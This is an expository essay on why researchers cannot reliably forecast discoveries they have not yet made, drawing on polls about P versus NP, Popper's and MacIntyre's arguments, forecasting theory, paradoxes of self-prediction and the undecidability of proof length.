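# Why a Field Cannot Forecast the Insights It Has Not Yet Had

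## What the argument claims

Researchers often have to say when their field will solve a problem that none of them yet knows how to solve. According to an argument with roots in the philosophy of science, their answers carry little information. People who have not yet had the idea needed for a solution cannot describe that idea or judge how far off it is, and they often fail to recognise it when it arrives. The argument is especially relevant to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because many of them rely on the opinions of AI researchers.

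As a graduate student in the mid-1970s, for example, Michael Sipser bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold that someone would settle P versus NP by the end of the century. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. No one settled it in time, and Sipser paid. When the computer scientist William Gasarch (2002) asked theorists for a date in *The P=?NP Poll*, Sipser guessed about 2025 and declined to bet again. The problem was still unsolved when that year ended.

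The argument is that a field cannot predict when it will solve a problem if it does not know what the solution requires. When Gasarch asked when P versus NP would be solved, a hundred people answered. Lance Fortnow guessed 2050 but did not stand by the number, because the field had no techniques that came close and the solution might come in "5 years or 500 years". Andy Klapper compared the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles attacked with a list of steps that would settle it if he could carry them out. Klapper knew of no such list for P versus NP, so he concluded that nobody had any idea what a solution would require or how long it would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar case about human-level AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 thought powered flight was fifty years away.

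### Insights and known steps

In this argument, an insight is an idea, concept or method that a problem's solution needs and that nobody in the field yet has. It need not be grand, and a new way of applying an existing technique counts. Of the 52 people who told Gasarch which techniques would settle P versus NP, 16 expected new ones, while the other 36 thought the right technique already existed and only the way to apply it was missing.

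A theoretical breakthrough is an insight that opens a problem or line of work that the field's existing ideas could not open. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, gives the example of Louis Pasteur. While studying chicken cholera, Pasteur accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak culture, and they fell ill and recovered. When he later gave them a culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. He then began studying protection by weakened strains, which he had not planned to do.

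Engineers building a larger telescope can list the parts, estimate their cost, and revise the schedule when the mirror is late. They may finish years behind, but they know throughout what they are waiting for. Astronomers cannot plan what they will see through the telescope in the same way, as Loeb (2012) points out in *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*. In the early 1960s, a NASA panel advised against putting an X-ray telescope in space because it would show only stars like the Sun. The satellite Uhuru went up after a decade's delay, and X-ray astronomy went on to find accreting black holes, the remnants of supernovae, and clusters of galaxies.

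Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call the two sorts of work "grind" and "insight". They argue that people are quite good at predicting grind, at least when they are not running the project themselves. Video games involve a good deal of creative work, yet publishers' release dates are seldom absurd, though often optimistic. Their example of insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. They ask how anyone would estimate the time to a proof, and say only that the problem's age suggests it is not about to be solved.

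That example is now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, certified it a day later. Armstrong and Sotala were right to hint that a proof was not imminent, since it took another fourteen years, but nobody could have predicted that figure from their hint.

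The proof also shows that a problem can be solved before anyone fully understands the solution. It runs to about 17 million lines of code, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. Someone who had forecast the date of a proof could check that forecast in November 2026, but someone who had forecast its key ideas might have to wait for mathematicians to identify them.

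### Four kinds of forecast

People who ask whether anyone can forecast a discovery may be asking for any of four things:

- A content forecast is a prediction of what the insight will be. Ken Regan told Gasarch in 2002 that higher cohomology, a body of technique from algebra and topology, "seems inevitable" in a solution of P versus NP.
- An occurrence forecast is a prediction that someone will find a solution, without saying what it is. Of the 79 people who answered Gasarch's question about timing, 74 thought that the problem would yield eventually, and five said never.
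- A date forecast is a prediction, or a probability distribution, of when someone will find a solution. Robert Tarjan gave P versus NP a half-life of 25 to 50 years, which means an even chance of a solution within that time.
- A rate forecast is a prediction of how fast a field advances on some measure, without naming single discoveries. Moore's law, in its popular form, is the prediction that computers double in speed about every 18 months, whichever inventions bring the doubling about.

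Rescher sees no difficulty in principle with forecasting that a discovery will be made, only with forecasting what it will be. He ties this to a general trade-off in which more detailed claims are less secure. Someone looking at a tree may guess that it is 25 feet high, feel quite sure that it is between 20 and 30, and be absolutely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Regan's forecast is already risky, though it names only a region of mathematics. To make it detailed enough to be useful, he would have to write the proof. Two people replied "If I knew I would just use it" when Gasarch asked again, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), what kind of mathematics would work.

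A date forecast, by contrast, can have no content in it at all. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, recalls an article in *New Scientist* nine years earlier which took a small set of solved conjectures and used it to forecast a solution of P versus NP. The answer was a probability of roughly 50 percent by 2024. Whatever the merits of that number, nobody needed an idea about the proof to reach it. Tarjan did not need one either: he expected the solution to require new techniques that nobody could foresee, and he gave a half-life all the same. (He may not have quite believed it. If the chance per year stays constant, a half-life of 25 to 50 years puts the probability of a solution by 2100 somewhere between 74 and 93 percent, and he added that he would not bet on one before then.)

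Forecasting a field's rate of progress is further complicated because the field can advance steadily on one measure while standing still on another. In Gasarch's poll, Eric Bach warned against confusing faster ways of doing essentially the same thing, with Moore's law as his example, with progress in understanding why a computation is possible or impossible. He called the first easy and the second hard. A good record of forecasting the speed of computers therefore doesn't qualify someone to predict when a proof about them will be found, unless the proof can be shown to depend on that speed.

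### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To state an insight, a person must already have it.
2. To judge how far off a solution is, a person must know what is missing and how hard it is to get.
3. Researchers usually know this only once they have nearly solved the problem.
4. People can read the signs of an approaching breakthrough only afterwards.
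5. Therefore a field's own sense of distance is weak evidence about dates.

Premise 1 is a point of logic. Anyone who states the missing idea completely then has it, so it is no longer missing. Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre are the philosophers best known for building on this point. No survey or experiment could count against it, although much depends on how complete the statement has to be. On its own, the premise rules out only detailed forecasts of an idea's content, so it does not affect the *New Scientist* estimate.

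The argument therefore needs premise 2 to get from the content of an insight to its date, and premise 2 has two readings. On the first reading, judging the distance means listing the remaining work, estimating each item and adding up the estimates, as a project manager does. The premise is then true almost by definition, because nobody can add up a list they don't have. The second reading is that there is no other way to arrive at a useful date. This is a much larger claim, and its truth depends on whether methods that ignore the missing idea, such as measuring how long similar problems lasted, work in practice.

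Premise 3 is an empirical claim about what usually happens. How far ahead experts can see the last steps to a solution may vary between fields, and it seems to have varied between two great problems of mathematics within a few months of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the problem of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians believe the proof is correct. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone had agreed that, of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, this one would be solved next. The Riemann hypothesis is on the same list, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many experts had spent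 little time attacking it directly because they saw no clear path. Hairer's remark does not refute premise 3, because he was speaking after the announcement and recalled only the order in which people expected the problems to be solved, not the year. A record of what experts said about many problems before anyone solved them could refute it.

Premise 4, that people can read the signs only afterwards, is also an empirical claim, though it is more about how people interpret what they see than about what they lack. For example, complexity theorists have proved that certain techniques can never settle P versus NP. In 2002 Gasarch counted these results as progress of a kind. By 2019 he was joking that his friends and family laughed when he told them so. If somebody settles P versus NP in 2030, historians may well describe these theorems as groundwork, but if nobody has settled it by 2130, the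 same theorems will look like a century of being stuck. According to premise 4, nobody can tell today which description fits.

The conclusion is about how much an expert's feeling that a solution is near or remote should influence anyone else. It does not follow from the premises with the certainty of a proof, and a claim of this kind does not need to. The share of respondents expecting a solution before 2100 rose from 53 percent in Gasarch's 2012 poll to 66 percent in his 2019 poll, which surprised him because he could think of little or no progress in between. The two polls drew different people and he had changed the format, so the rise may reflect who answered. Still, we would expect this kind of change if people's sense of how far away a solution is had little to do with how far away it actually is. A more exact claim requires three ideas from the theory of forecasting.

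### Calibration, base rates and likelihood ratios

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to each of a hundred events, and about twenty of them occur, she is well calibrated at that level.

The 2002 poll shows why calibration is hard to measure for discoveries. Of the 79 people who answered Gasarch's question about timing, 17 named a date before 2020, and all 17 were wrong. But if we treat the share of answers as the group's probability, the group gave a solution before 2020 about a 22 percent chance. That left a 78 percent chance of no solution, so the outcome doesn't show that the group as a whole was poorly calibrated. Because each problem supplies only one outcome, testing calibration requires many problems, with the forecasts written down beforehand.

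A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases. A forecaster can use one without knowing the missing idea, but she still has to decide which past cases to count. *New Scientist* compared P versus NP with conjectures that mathematicians had already solved and gave even odds of a solution by 2024. Jeff Ullman told Gasarch that the field probably did not have even the names of the techniques it would need. He still guessed a hundred years, which pointed to 2100, because the great problems he thought comparable, such as the four-colour theorem, had lasted about that long. The 2024 date has passed without a solution. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that before that November only one of the seven Clay problems, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved, and P versus NP is among the other six.

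A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Here the observation is that experts report seeing no way to solve a problem, and the hypotheses are that a solution will come within ten years and that it will not. The rule for combining the report with what one believed before is short:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, base rates suggest a 20 percent chance of a solution within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. Experts see no way forward in 90 percent of the cases where the solution is more than ten years off. How much a forecaster learns from their report depends on how often they also see no way forward when the solution is less than ten years off. If that happens in only 10 percent of such cases, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 10/90, or about 0.11, and the chance of a solution within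 ten years drops from 20 percent to under 3 percent, so she learns a great deal. If it happens in 80 percent of such cases, the ratio is 80/90, or about 0.89, and the chance drops only to 18 percent, so she would do about as well to stay with the base rate.

The argument concludes that the ratio is usually near one, and premises 3 and 4 are reasons to expect the figure of 80 percent rather than 10. The same test applies to optimism. Sipser's confidence in the 1970s would have been good evidence of an early solution only if theorists feel that confident much more often about problems that are about to be solved than about problems that will not be solved in their lifetimes.

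## Why the content of an insight cannot be stated in advance

The premise that nobody can state an insight without already having it comes from a dispute about politics. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, used it in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief that history follows scientific laws from which people can predict its future course, and Marxism was a leading example. As the philosopher David Gordon explains in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, Marxists hold that the laws of economics produce worse and worse crises until capitalism falls and socialism replaces it. (Gordon adds that some readers think Marx described only tendencies, in which case Popper had the wrong target.)

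Popper dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the people who had died because fascists and communists believed in laws of historical destiny. Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, thought Popper's logical argument served a political purpose. On his reading, Popper believed that totalitarian rule draws its justification from theories that treat a society as a whole with laws of its own, so refuting those theories would also show that total control is impossible. Marcuse wrote that the argument did not involve much ingenuity.

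### From future knowledge to future history

Popper had developed the book's main arguments by 1935, and he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He meant the preface to refute it outright. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces his outline, which in paraphrase runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
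2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicists aim at such a theory, so historicism collapses.

Popper argued that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery. Popper found his argument convincing but conceded that it was not a logical proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere, about predictors that try to forecast their own results.

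Even if we cannot predict future knowledge, we may still be able to predict some of history. Knowledge influences history, but so do harvests and birth rates, and whatever knowledge does not influence remains open to prediction. Popper claimed to have ruled out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may affect the events in question. He accepted that economists can test their theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. For instance, an economist may predict that higher interest rates will reduce borrowing without claiming to know what the economy will look like in 2100.

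Gordon thinks Marxists could accept this and still predict the fall of capitalism, because people who cannot know all the important developments of the future may know some of them. He mentions an obvious Popperian reply, which he thinks fails, but doesn't say what it is. Presumably it is that somebody might discover a way to save capitalism. A Marxist would then have to show that capitalism will fall whatever anyone discovers. That would be hard, but it is easy to show the same for some other predictions. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in the next century without knowing that century's physics, because the eclipse will happen whatever physicists discover.

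### MacIntyre's wheel

The best-known illustration of the argument is in Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), where he credits it to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realises that he has just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it later.

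MacIntyre argues more generally that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that if the invention depends on a radically new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it. Ballor, in *Tempering predictions of progress*, quotes his conclusion: "The notion of the prediction of radical conceptual innovation is itself conceptually incoherent."

MacIntyre's opponents were managers and civil servants, who claim authority on the ground that social science gives them laws with predictive power. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) he had already argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability which the things social scientists study do not have. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, *After Virtue* lists four sources of unpredictability in human affairs:

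- radical conceptual innovation;
- each person's inability to predict some of his or her own future actions;
- the game-like character of social life;
- pure contingency, where a small detail changes the outcome.

MacIntyre did not think that these make all prediction impossible, and he counted the ability to plan as essential to human flourishing.

Rivalry and accident can upset forecasts of both research and politics. A laboratory may lose its best student to a competitor just before she would have solved the problem. But someone can correctly predict her departure without causing it, while anyone who describes the wheel before it exists has already invented it. Only conceptual innovation produces this contradiction, so it is the only item on the list that bears on the premise.

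MacIntyre restricts his claim to radically new concepts because Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before they existed, and so, in a way, did whoever first told the story of Icarus. He argues that anyone who knows what a bird and a machine are can put together the idea of a flying machine, so the idea may be new but is not radically new. Ballor responds in the same way to a speech in which Bill Gates predicted, largely correctly, that some of the most important advances in software would come from speech recognition, tablets that recognise handwriting, and touch screens. Gates was speaking to a technology council in Virginia. Ballor replies that these advances alter and combine concepts people already have, so MacIntyre's argument does not apply to them.

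MacIntyre's argument risks circularity. If every invention that somebody foresaw turns out to combine old concepts, no invention could count against it. Even the wheel might be a combination of a sledge and a rolling log. It is safer to ask what people could and could not state about each invention beforehand. The first teller of the Icarus story could imagine a man with wings but could not have explained how to balance and steer a powered machine in the air, which the Wright brothers had to work out.

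### Questions that nobody can ask yet

Rescher makes a stronger claim than Popper or MacIntyre. He argues that people of an earlier period lack the concepts of later science, so they often cannot even ask its questions. Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics, nor Newton quantum physics, without first learning the later science from the ground up. The ancients did not know that their swords contained carbon and conducted electricity, and they had no concept of either. If someone had told them the half-life of californium, they would not have understood. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* gives a social example. The Romans could not have wondered how computers would affect the economy of the twenty-first century, because they had never thought of electronic computers.

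Rescher's explanation is that new questions arise from the answers to old ones. He even says that most of the questions scientists now work on could not have been raised a generation ago. He gives no count, and some famous questions are much older. P versus NP dates from the early 1970s, and the Riemann hypothesis from 1859.

Once people can state a problem, they can try to forecast when it will be solved, even if the solution will need concepts that nobody has yet. Pierre de Fermat's contemporaries could have understood his Last Theorem, though they could not have followed Wiles's proof, which relies on mathematics from three centuries later. But nobody in ancient Athens could have forecast when quantum electrodynamics would be discovered or what it would contain, because nobody had the concepts needed to name it.

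Rescher accepts that some things about the future of science can be predicted. He allows that someone may predict that a discovery will be made. He also says with confidence that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, and denies only that anyone can say how it will do so.

### Is the argument true only by definition?

Gordon's main objection is that Popper's argument is empty. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge people will have later and do not have now. By definition, then, we have none of it, but this doesn't establish how much of it there will be. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will not know some of the answers on a multiple-choice exam, because it is impossible to know the right answer to a question you don't know the right answer to. The professor's reason is true, but a student could still get full marks.

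The fact that we have not yet made future discoveries does not by itself rule out all forecasting, but it is easy to think that it does. The journalist Samuel Brittan wrote in 2005 that Popper's book made all forecasting hopeless, because events will depend on discoveries that "by definition we do not have today". Routledge, the book's publisher, uses his line to advertise it.

The best reply is to take the missing premise from history. People have repeatedly learned things that nobody anticipated, so we can reasonably expect that they will again. Gordon expects this too, and rightly denies only that Popper established it by logic. Popper's refutation of historicism therefore rests partly on experience, although he claimed to have refuted it for "strictly logical reasons".

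Gordon's objection is much weaker when the subject is an unsolved problem. Complexity theorists know without Popper's argument that they lack something, because they have no proof that settles P versus NP. They may still be wrong about how much they lack. If the 36 people who told Gasarch that the right technique already existed were correct, much of the solution is already part of present knowledge, and a good guesser could describe a fair amount of it today.

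Popper's use of the word "know" causes a further difficulty. Mises Wire points out that Popper uses "knowledge" to mean, roughly, what people accept as part of science, mathematics and other disciplines. But someone can state an idea long before anyone accepts it. Fermat stated his Last Theorem in the seventeenth century, and a nineteenth-century mathematician who believed it could have forecast that his successors would one day know it to be true. He would have anticipated what mathematicians came to know only in the 1990s.

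The same thing can happen in the empirical sciences. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that a claim must withstand tests of predictive success before it counts as an addition to scientific knowledge. By that standard, a chemist may write down a correct theory on Monday that becomes knowledge only when the experiments succeed on Friday. (The standard also raises the stakes of MacIntyre's argument, since a social science that could not predict anything would then contain no knowledge at all.)

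Popper's sentence is therefore false if read literally, but replacing "know" with "have" can repair it. The nineteenth-century mathematician had Fermat's statement but not the proof, which contained the insight needed to solve the problem. The chemist has her idea on Monday and lacks only the evidence. Nobody can state an idea completely without having it, whether or not they can show it is correct.

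The repaired version allows lucky guesses. Popper could accept these, because he had ruled out only prediction by rational or scientific methods. A field also gains little from them, because nobody can tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones until someone checks them.

Under the repaired version, a field is unable to state an insight only while none of its members has it. MacIntyre's inventor could keep quiet about his wheel and correctly predict that a neighbouring tribe would invent one too. Similarly, Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for years, and shortly before he announced his proof in 1993 he could have forecast its content better than anyone else. He would still have got part of it wrong, because the proof had a gap, and he needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to find the idea that closed it.

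### Television before anyone could build it

Some critics of the argument question how much detail a prediction needs. Gordon mentions their favourite case but does not rely on it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. Their prediction was true and fairly specific, but they had not invented television by making it.

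*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) examines how radically new technologies such as radar, the turbojet and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA) come into being. Arthur argues that to invent is to link a purpose or need with an effect that can satisfy it. When existing methods do not serve the purpose, the inventor has to look for a new principle, which he defines as the idea of an effect in action. The people who foresaw television had a purpose, to let viewers see distant events as they happen, but they lacked the principle. They could not say which effects would turn a moving scene into a signal, and the signal back into a picture, quickly enough for anyone to watch.

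A description of what a solution must do lets people recognize one but doesn't tell them how to produce it. Anyone who understood the prediction of television could have recognized a working set without knowing how to build one. Similarly, complexity theorists can say exactly what a proof that P differs from NP would have to establish, but that doesn't tell them what ideas the proof would use.

Patent lawyers draw a similar line. Seymore (2025) explains that under current doctrine an invention begins with conception, when the inventor forms "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". By that standard, the people who foresaw television had not conceived it. Seymore also argues that the doctrine fits some inventions badly, including serendipitous discoveries, and that courts use legal fictions to make them fit. Pasteur, for example, protected his chickens before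 he had thought of doing so. In such a case, even the discoverer could not have described the function in advance, so a forecaster has even less to go on than for television.

MacIntyre's example makes it hard to see the difference between what an invention does and how it works, because describing a wheel's shape comes close to explaining how to make one. Suppose his Stone Age forecaster had instead predicted that someone would find a way for one man to move a load that now takes ten. His friend would have understood the prediction immediately, without either of them having invented anything.

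There are also many degrees between saying only what an insight would do and giving its complete method. Regan's "higher cohomology" falls somewhere between the two. Theorems showing that certain techniques cannot settle P versus NP narrow down what the missing idea could be. This is information about the content of an insight that nobody has yet, and neither Popper nor MacIntyre gives any reason why a field could not collect more of it. Their argument excludes only a description so complete that anyone who understood it would have the insight.

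Even well-informed people can disagree about whether something is possible when given a description of its function. In a 1920 book (which Rescher misdates to 1950), the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs before anyone knew how to make one. Rescher quotes the response of Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who thought it highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Millikan understood what an atomic bomb would be but was wrong about whether anyone could ever make one, which is a question about occurrence.

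### Forecasts that leave the idea unnamed

"Someone will prove that P differs from NP before 2100" is a prediction about an insight that doesn't state the insight. A logician would write it as a claim that there is some x such that x is a proof and somebody finds x before 2100. People can have good grounds for a claim of this form without being able to name the x. For example, we know without asking that at least two people in a room of 367 share a birthday. The contradiction in the story of the wheel doesn't arise here, because it came from having to say what x was.

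The birthday example shows that such grounds can exist, but not that anyone has them for discoveries. Ballor thinks they are statistical. On his view, radical innovations are quite likely to happen, although we cannot know what they will be. Popper himself needs a forecast of this kind, because his argument works against predictions of future history only if knowledge will keep growing in ways that change history. So he cannot consistently hold that nothing about future knowledge can be rationally predicted.

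Rescher points out that we can estimate how much gold or oil remains undiscovered because we know the extent of the earth, but we cannot say what share of all knowledge we have found because we do not know the extent of what there is to know. This is a good objection to the claim that physics is nine-tenths complete. It does not affect rate forecasts, such as how fast computers will become, because we can measure speed without knowing its upper limit.

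A useful rate forecast also doesn't have to explain what drives the rate. MacIntyre cites a study in which economists' forecasts for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did worse than assuming that growth would continue at its average of the previous ten years. He uses the result to embarrass economists, and it concerns economic growth rather than discoveries, but it also shows that a forecaster who ignores the causes can do better than one who relies on a sophisticated theory of them.

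Defenders of the argument can extend it to dates only by also claiming that someone must know the missing idea to usefully estimate how long the search will take, and logic does not support that claim.

Rescher quotes with approval an anonymous writer in *Scientific American*, who in 1920 compared the forecaster of pure science to a scribe on a dock. People ask the scribe what a scientist who has set out across an uncharted sea will find on the other side. If the scribe knew, the scientist would not have to make the voyage. The scribe may well have a record of how long earlier voyages took, but its usefulness depends on how closely this voyage resembles them.

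## Whether a predictor can foresee its own discoveries

*Can we predict the future course of history?* reports that Popper, in the separate proof he mentioned in 1957, claimed to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He outlined the proof in a two-part paper in 1950 and gave it in full in *The Open Universe*, which he wrote in the 1950s but did not publish until 1982. Because he extended it from single predictors to whole societies, it should also apply to researchers who try to forecast their own field's discoveries.

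### Popper's predictor

Popper started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's thought experiment, in which an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle could calculate the entire future. Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, explains that Popper replaced this intelligence with a machine he called a predictor, which is part of the physical world and measures and calculates with only finite precision. Popper then defined scientific determinism as the claim that, for every prediction task, somebody could build a predictor to carry it out from inside the world. To refute this, he needed only one task that no predictor can carry out, and he chose predicting the predictor's own future.

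Part of the proof depends on time. In outline it runs:

1. At noon a machine begins to write a complete description of the state it will be in at one o'clock.
2. Its state at one o'clock will include a record of everything it has written since noon.
3. The description must therefore reproduce that whole record, and the machine must also write down the initial conditions from which it calculates.
4. Writing takes time, so by one o'clock the machine cannot have copied everything it wrote and added the initial conditions as well.
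5. The machine therefore finishes only after one o'clock, when the description is no longer a prediction.

Popper compared a predictor trying to foresee its own discoveries to a man drawing a plan of the room he is in. The plan is never complete, because it would have to show the movement his hand is making at that moment.

The proof applies only to a machine that is supposed to predict all its future states. A computer whose program clears its memory at 12:59 can still correctly predict at noon that the memory will be blank at one o'clock. The biologist John Maynard Smith, in *The Open Universe* (London Review of Books), found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty", which leaves room for probable predictions.

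In 1950 Popper also used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer whether, at some later time, it will be able to settle the consistency of all the information it contains by then. He argued that since the consistency question is undecidable, the computer cannot predict whether it will be able to settle it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that someone could build a better predictor that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, and the error message would be easy to predict. Mathematicians could hardly refuse mathematical questions, but few of their problems concern the consistency of everything they know. Rummens and Cuypers do not find Popper's 1950 arguments fully convincing, and think he seems to admit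 as much.

### From one machine to a society

Popper's proof does not depend on how many parts a predictor has, so he also applied it to societies of predictors that exchange results. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict what it will know later. For this purpose, researchers who read one another's papers count as one large predictor. To describe completely what they will have written by 2040, they would have to write all of it, including the description, before 2040.

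Popper thought it would not help to have one member of the field make the prediction for the rest. Takács explains Popper's reasoning in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Once a system gets information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does. The two then form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself.

Suppose a complexity theorist works out everything her colleagues will prove in the next ten years. If she tells them, they can publish the proofs now and spend the ten years on something else, so her forecast will be wrong. If she keeps quiet, she may be right, but only by acting as an outsider to the field. She has also done the field's next ten years of work herself, so someone in the field already has those insights.

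Outsiders can foresee a discovery when they are much better at the task than the people trying to make it. A strong chess program can predict how a novice will eventually solve a puzzle because it can already solve the puzzle itself. Nobody has that advantage over the people working on P versus NP.

Baczyński reports the philosopher Anthony O'Hear's objection that Popper's proof concerns only knowledge about one's own knowledge and is too narrow to refute determinism. O'Hear may be right, but a field's knowledge of its own future knowledge is what matters here. A more serious limitation of the proof is that people who ask when someone will settle P versus NP want to know one fact about complexity theory, not a complete description of the field in 2040.

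### A device that does the opposite

Even one fact can be impossible to predict for someone who must announce the prediction. Takács, adapting an example by the philosopher Richard Holton, describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. A predictor with complete knowledge of the box and unlimited computing power must record its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. A sensor detects the choice, and a simple circuit lights the other bulb. The prediction is wrong either way, so more knowledge wouldn't help.

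Rummens and Cuypers put the same paradox into equations. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the device makes A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

That does not make the outcome uncertain. Suppose the predictor's program presses 0 whenever it finds no solution. Then A will be 1, and anyone who knows the program can work this out. The predictor may have the correct answer in its memory. The difficulty, as Rummens (2022) points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, is that it cannot reveal the answer without making it false.

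An observer who does not interfere has no such difficulty. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish embedded prediction, made by a system inside the universe, from external prediction, made by an observer outside it. The laws of nature supply two equations, which already fix the embedded prediction, P, and the actual outcome, A. The external observer makes a separate prediction, P*, and sets it equal to A, which gives three equations in three unknowns. For the embedded predictor, P = A adds a third equation but no new unknown, so there may be no solution.

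Rummens later conceded that it is unclear what powers an observer outside the universe would have, and that it might be best to drop the idea. For most purposes, a forecaster only needs to have no noticeable effect on what she forecasts. Astronomers who calculate Jupiter's orbit do, in principle, affect it by moving matter around as they work, but they can safely ignore the effect. A forecast in a sealed envelope may have almost as little effect. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any implication for the predictability of deterministic systems. In the example of the bulbs, at least, anyone who doesn't have to press a button can predict the outcome perfectly.

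Takács objects that Rummens and Cuypers overlook the case of a predictor that predicts itself. In Takács's example, Peter's brain is deterministic, and a computer calculates what he will decide and shows him the answer. Reading the answer changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes the brain that will make the decision. The prediction is therefore not guaranteed to be right, but it still can be. If Peter reads that he will have coffee with breakfast, he may well have it.

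Researchers are more like Peter than like the box. Nobody will withhold a proof that P differs from NP to make Tarjan's estimate of the problem's half-life wrong. But published forecasts can affect research, for instance by attracting people to a problem that looks close to being solved. Rummens and Cuypers write this kind of dependence as P = f(P) and think such equations generally have no solution. That seems too pessimistic. A yes-or-no outcome can depend on a yes-or-no prediction in four ways: it can be always yes, always no, the same as the prediction, or the opposite, and a correct prediction is impossible only when it is the opposite.

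Probabilities make the problem easier still. Suppose, in an invented example, that the chance of a solution within ten years is 30 percent if the published forecast is zero, and rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points in the forecast. An accurate forecaster has to publish a probability p for which

p = 0.3 + 0.2p

The answer is 37.5 percent. Some accurate probability always exists if the true chance changes continuously with the published one, but to find it, the forecaster has to know how her readers will react.

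### No computable limit on the length of a proof

The bulbs are hard to predict only because the predictor has to announce its answer. The box itself is easy to work out. Mathematical logic sets another limit, which comes from the difficulty of the problems themselves. In many theories, no computer program can use the length of a statement to calculate an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, which would help estimate how much work a conjecture will take.

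A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof that are exact enough for a computer to check any proof. A theorem is a statement that has a proof. The theory is undecidable if no program can determine, for every statement, whether it is a theorem. Logicians have known since the 1930s that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is undecidable if it is consistent.

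Now suppose that some program could compute a function f(n) such that every theorem with n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. Then anyone could decide whether a given statement is a theorem:

1. Count the symbols in the statement and call the number n.
2. Compute f(n).
3. List every string of at most f(n) symbols. The alphabet is finite, so the list is finite too.
4. Check whether any string on the list is a proof of the statement.
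5. If one of them is, the statement is a theorem. If none is, the statement has no proof, because any theorem of that length would have had a proof on the list.

This procedure would always end with the right answer, so the theory would be decidable. But the theory is undecidable, so no program can compute f. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and a limit of 1,000 symbols, the list would contain more than 10^1301 strings. This doesn't affect the argument, because undecidability rules out slow programs as well as fast ones.

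A program that examined the whole statement instead of just counting its symbols would do no better. Only finitely many statements have n symbols, so f(n) could be the largest limit the program gives for any of them.

So for any computable function proposed as a limit on proof length, infinitely many theorems have no proof within that limit. (If there were only finitely many exceptions, a programmer could add them to the program by hand.) Short statements can therefore need enormously long proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Wiles's proof is more than a hundred pages long, although nobody has shown that a much shorter one is impossible.

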